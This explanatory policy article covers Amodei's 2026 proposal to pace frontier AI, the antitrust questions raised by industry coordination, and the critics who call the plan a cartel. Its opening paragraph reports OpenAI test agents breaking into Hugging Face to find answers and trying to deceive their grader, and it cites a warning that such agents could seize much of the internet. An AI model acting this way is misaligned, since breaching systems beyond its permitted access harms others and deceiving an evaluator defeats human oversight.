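In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on hacking tasks. Its agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they expected to find some of the answers there. They also tried to deceive the program grading them. Amodei cited this incident in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He warned that a somewhat more capable group of agents with the same faults could seize control of much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

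He concluded, as quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading laboratory with much the same access as employees. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and he wanted an antitrust waiver to allow this. Governments would also negotiate with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and perhaps ending with a full pause.

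Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of this within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised to admit evaluators as well, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Governments were much less keen. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold China back (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

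Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June, when he compared AI models to aircraft that must pass inspection before they fly. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already under consideration there. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

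On 30 November Amodei published a stronger set of principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could halt training or release. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a careless company could still be liable for harm even if it obeyed the rules.

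The most original principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, where AI designs its own successors without people. A developer whose new model was much more capable would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed the first stage of its next model's training from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

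A wait like this delays research by less than the length of the wait, because staff can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the next model needs 12 units of research, and staff complete two units a month with the newest model or 1.5 with the previous one. Without a wait, the work takes six months. With a three-month wait, it takes six and three-quarter months, a delay of about three weeks. A 14-day wait delays the work by about four days. The main benefit may be that people have time to examine the new model before staff use it to develop the next one.

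Such a limit would be hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express compares it with missile treaties, which satellites could verify by counting missiles. A rate of self-improvement cannot be measured this way, so the proposal relies heavily on evaluators inside the laboratories. But thezvi reports that companies have not given these evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

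The Bulgarian news site Actualno points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September. Anthropic released two in November. This is consistent with their promises, because they had offered to slow down, not to stop, but it makes how much restraint they have shown difficult to measure.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A joint limit on how fast AI improves could easily look like a limit on output, because better models are what these companies sell.

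A good motive may do little to protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Companies that agreed to slow AI development because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

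Shared tests and safety standards have a better chance under antitrust law, but courts look at who writes them. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* stresses that a court can find that a standard serves its authors' commercial interests without deciding that their safety concerns are false.

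In guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement between February and May 2026, but had not published one by the time of AI Central's report. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, together have about half of the market for generative AI, so a collaboration between them would exceed both the old threshold and the 25 per cent threshold that the think tank ICLE has proposed for joint research.

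An analysis published in ProMarket in April raised the related objection that Project Glasswing might breach the Sherman Act, because its members shared sensitive technical information and had exclusive use of a model. It added that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting their models. The objection would be strongest if competing members had a say in keeping rivals out. If Anthropic alone chose the members, it was mostly deciding whom to sell its own product to, and American law gives companies a lot of freedom to do that.

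On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. They will have to show that the companies actually agreed. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a case against the telephone companies descended from the Bell System. Customers had accused the companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory, but their similar behaviour was not enough to support the claim, because each might have had its own reasons to stay out.

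The same may be true of "Dario is right." Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that hurts competitors, as the court held in 1961 in a case about railways that had campaigned against lorry firms. Secretly agreeing on a timetable for releasing models would be very different. Anthropic needs no permission to delay its own next model, provided it made that decision alone.

### "If it looks like a cartel"

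The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes pacing as a cartel. It argues that AI companies are losing money because they have to outspend one another, and that an agreement would let them cut spending without fear of being overtaken. It compares the plan with one that the president of General Electric promoted in the 1930s, under which trade associations would have kept prices high with the government's help.

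AI developers have a financial motive to agree to slow down. Suppose two developers each spend $15 billion a year on new models, mainly to stop the other from taking their customers. If they agreed to halve this spending, neither would lose customers and each would save $7.5 billion a year, but their customers would wait longer for better models. An outsider might be unable to tell an agreement made for safety from one made for profit.

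But a cartel of leaders would work only if something also held back the followers, who would otherwise keep improving and catch up, so critics pay close attention to the regulation that Amodei wants alongside it. The American Conservative predicts that onerous rules "will strangle new companies in the cradle" and suspects that open-weight models are the real target. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit.

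Anthropic's proposals address part of this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company's June framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt small start-ups but not serious challengers, and as with DNA screening, the fixed costs of compliance would be a greater burden for those challengers than for the leaders.

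It would also be odd for a cartel to ask for inspection and liability. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his November principles would let a regulator stop Anthropic's own training. But critics can fairly ask who the inspectors would be. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would give Accenture a financial reason not to upset Anthropic.

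Other critics fear that the rules will be too weak. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that companies would write a mild federal standard and use it to displace stricter state laws. They cite Microsoft's support for a facial recognition law in Washington state that made audits optional, when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. Their warning fits Anthropic's October bill fairly well and the November principles much less. Congress has not yet passed either, so the wording that companies' lobbyists accept in private will matter more than the essays.

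### Four ways to slow down together

| | Private agreement | Antitrust waiver | Agency guidance | Law binding everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to slow down? | Companies that sign | Companies that sign | Companies that sign | Every developer the law covers |
| Can customers sue over the agreement? | Yes | Not within the waiver's limits, if Congress grants it | Yes, though a court may give the guidance some weight | There is no agreement to sue over |
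| What happens to a company that cheats? | The others probably stop complying too | Depends on the waiver's terms | The others probably stop complying too | The regulator can penalise it or halt its work |
| How soon could it begin? | Weeks | Months or longer | Months | Probably a year or more |
| What is the main danger? | A hidden cartel | A cartel with official protection | Companies rely on it and lose in court | Rules that favour the firms that helped to write them |

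A private agreement between companies would be quickest, but in the race model they have a strong incentive to cheat, and a court would not enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Companies that signed would also risk lawsuits from state governments and from customers, who can collect three times their losses if they win. Officials can promise not to prosecute, but they cannot stop these lawsuits.

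Only Congress can remove that risk. It has done so for emergencies through the Defense Production Act, which the government used during the Covid-19 pandemic to shield companies that coordinated medical supplies. A waiver for AI could cover security threats, accidents and test results, and exclude prices, customers and release dates. But Amodei wants companies to discuss the pace of progress itself, which is close to discussing release dates. A government official in the room, published minutes and an early expiry date for the waiver would help.

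Much useful cooperation probably needs no antitrust waiver, and Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Two companies that warn each other about a way around their safeguards are not limiting what they sell. The antitrust agencies could say so plainly in guidance, without action by Congress, and that would reassure cautious lawyers.

Slowing AI development by law has the clear advantage that careful companies do not lose customers to careless ones. It also lets voters' representatives set the pace. Some of them want far stricter limits than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build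 such AI first.

That worry applies less to his own speed limit. In the example above, a three-month wait delayed each new model by about three weeks. If the United States were six months ahead of China and only American companies had to wait, the lead would last for eight generations of models, or about four and a half years. The same arithmetic is also the best argument that a 90-day wait is too short, because three weeks per model would not be enough if safety research needs years to catch up.
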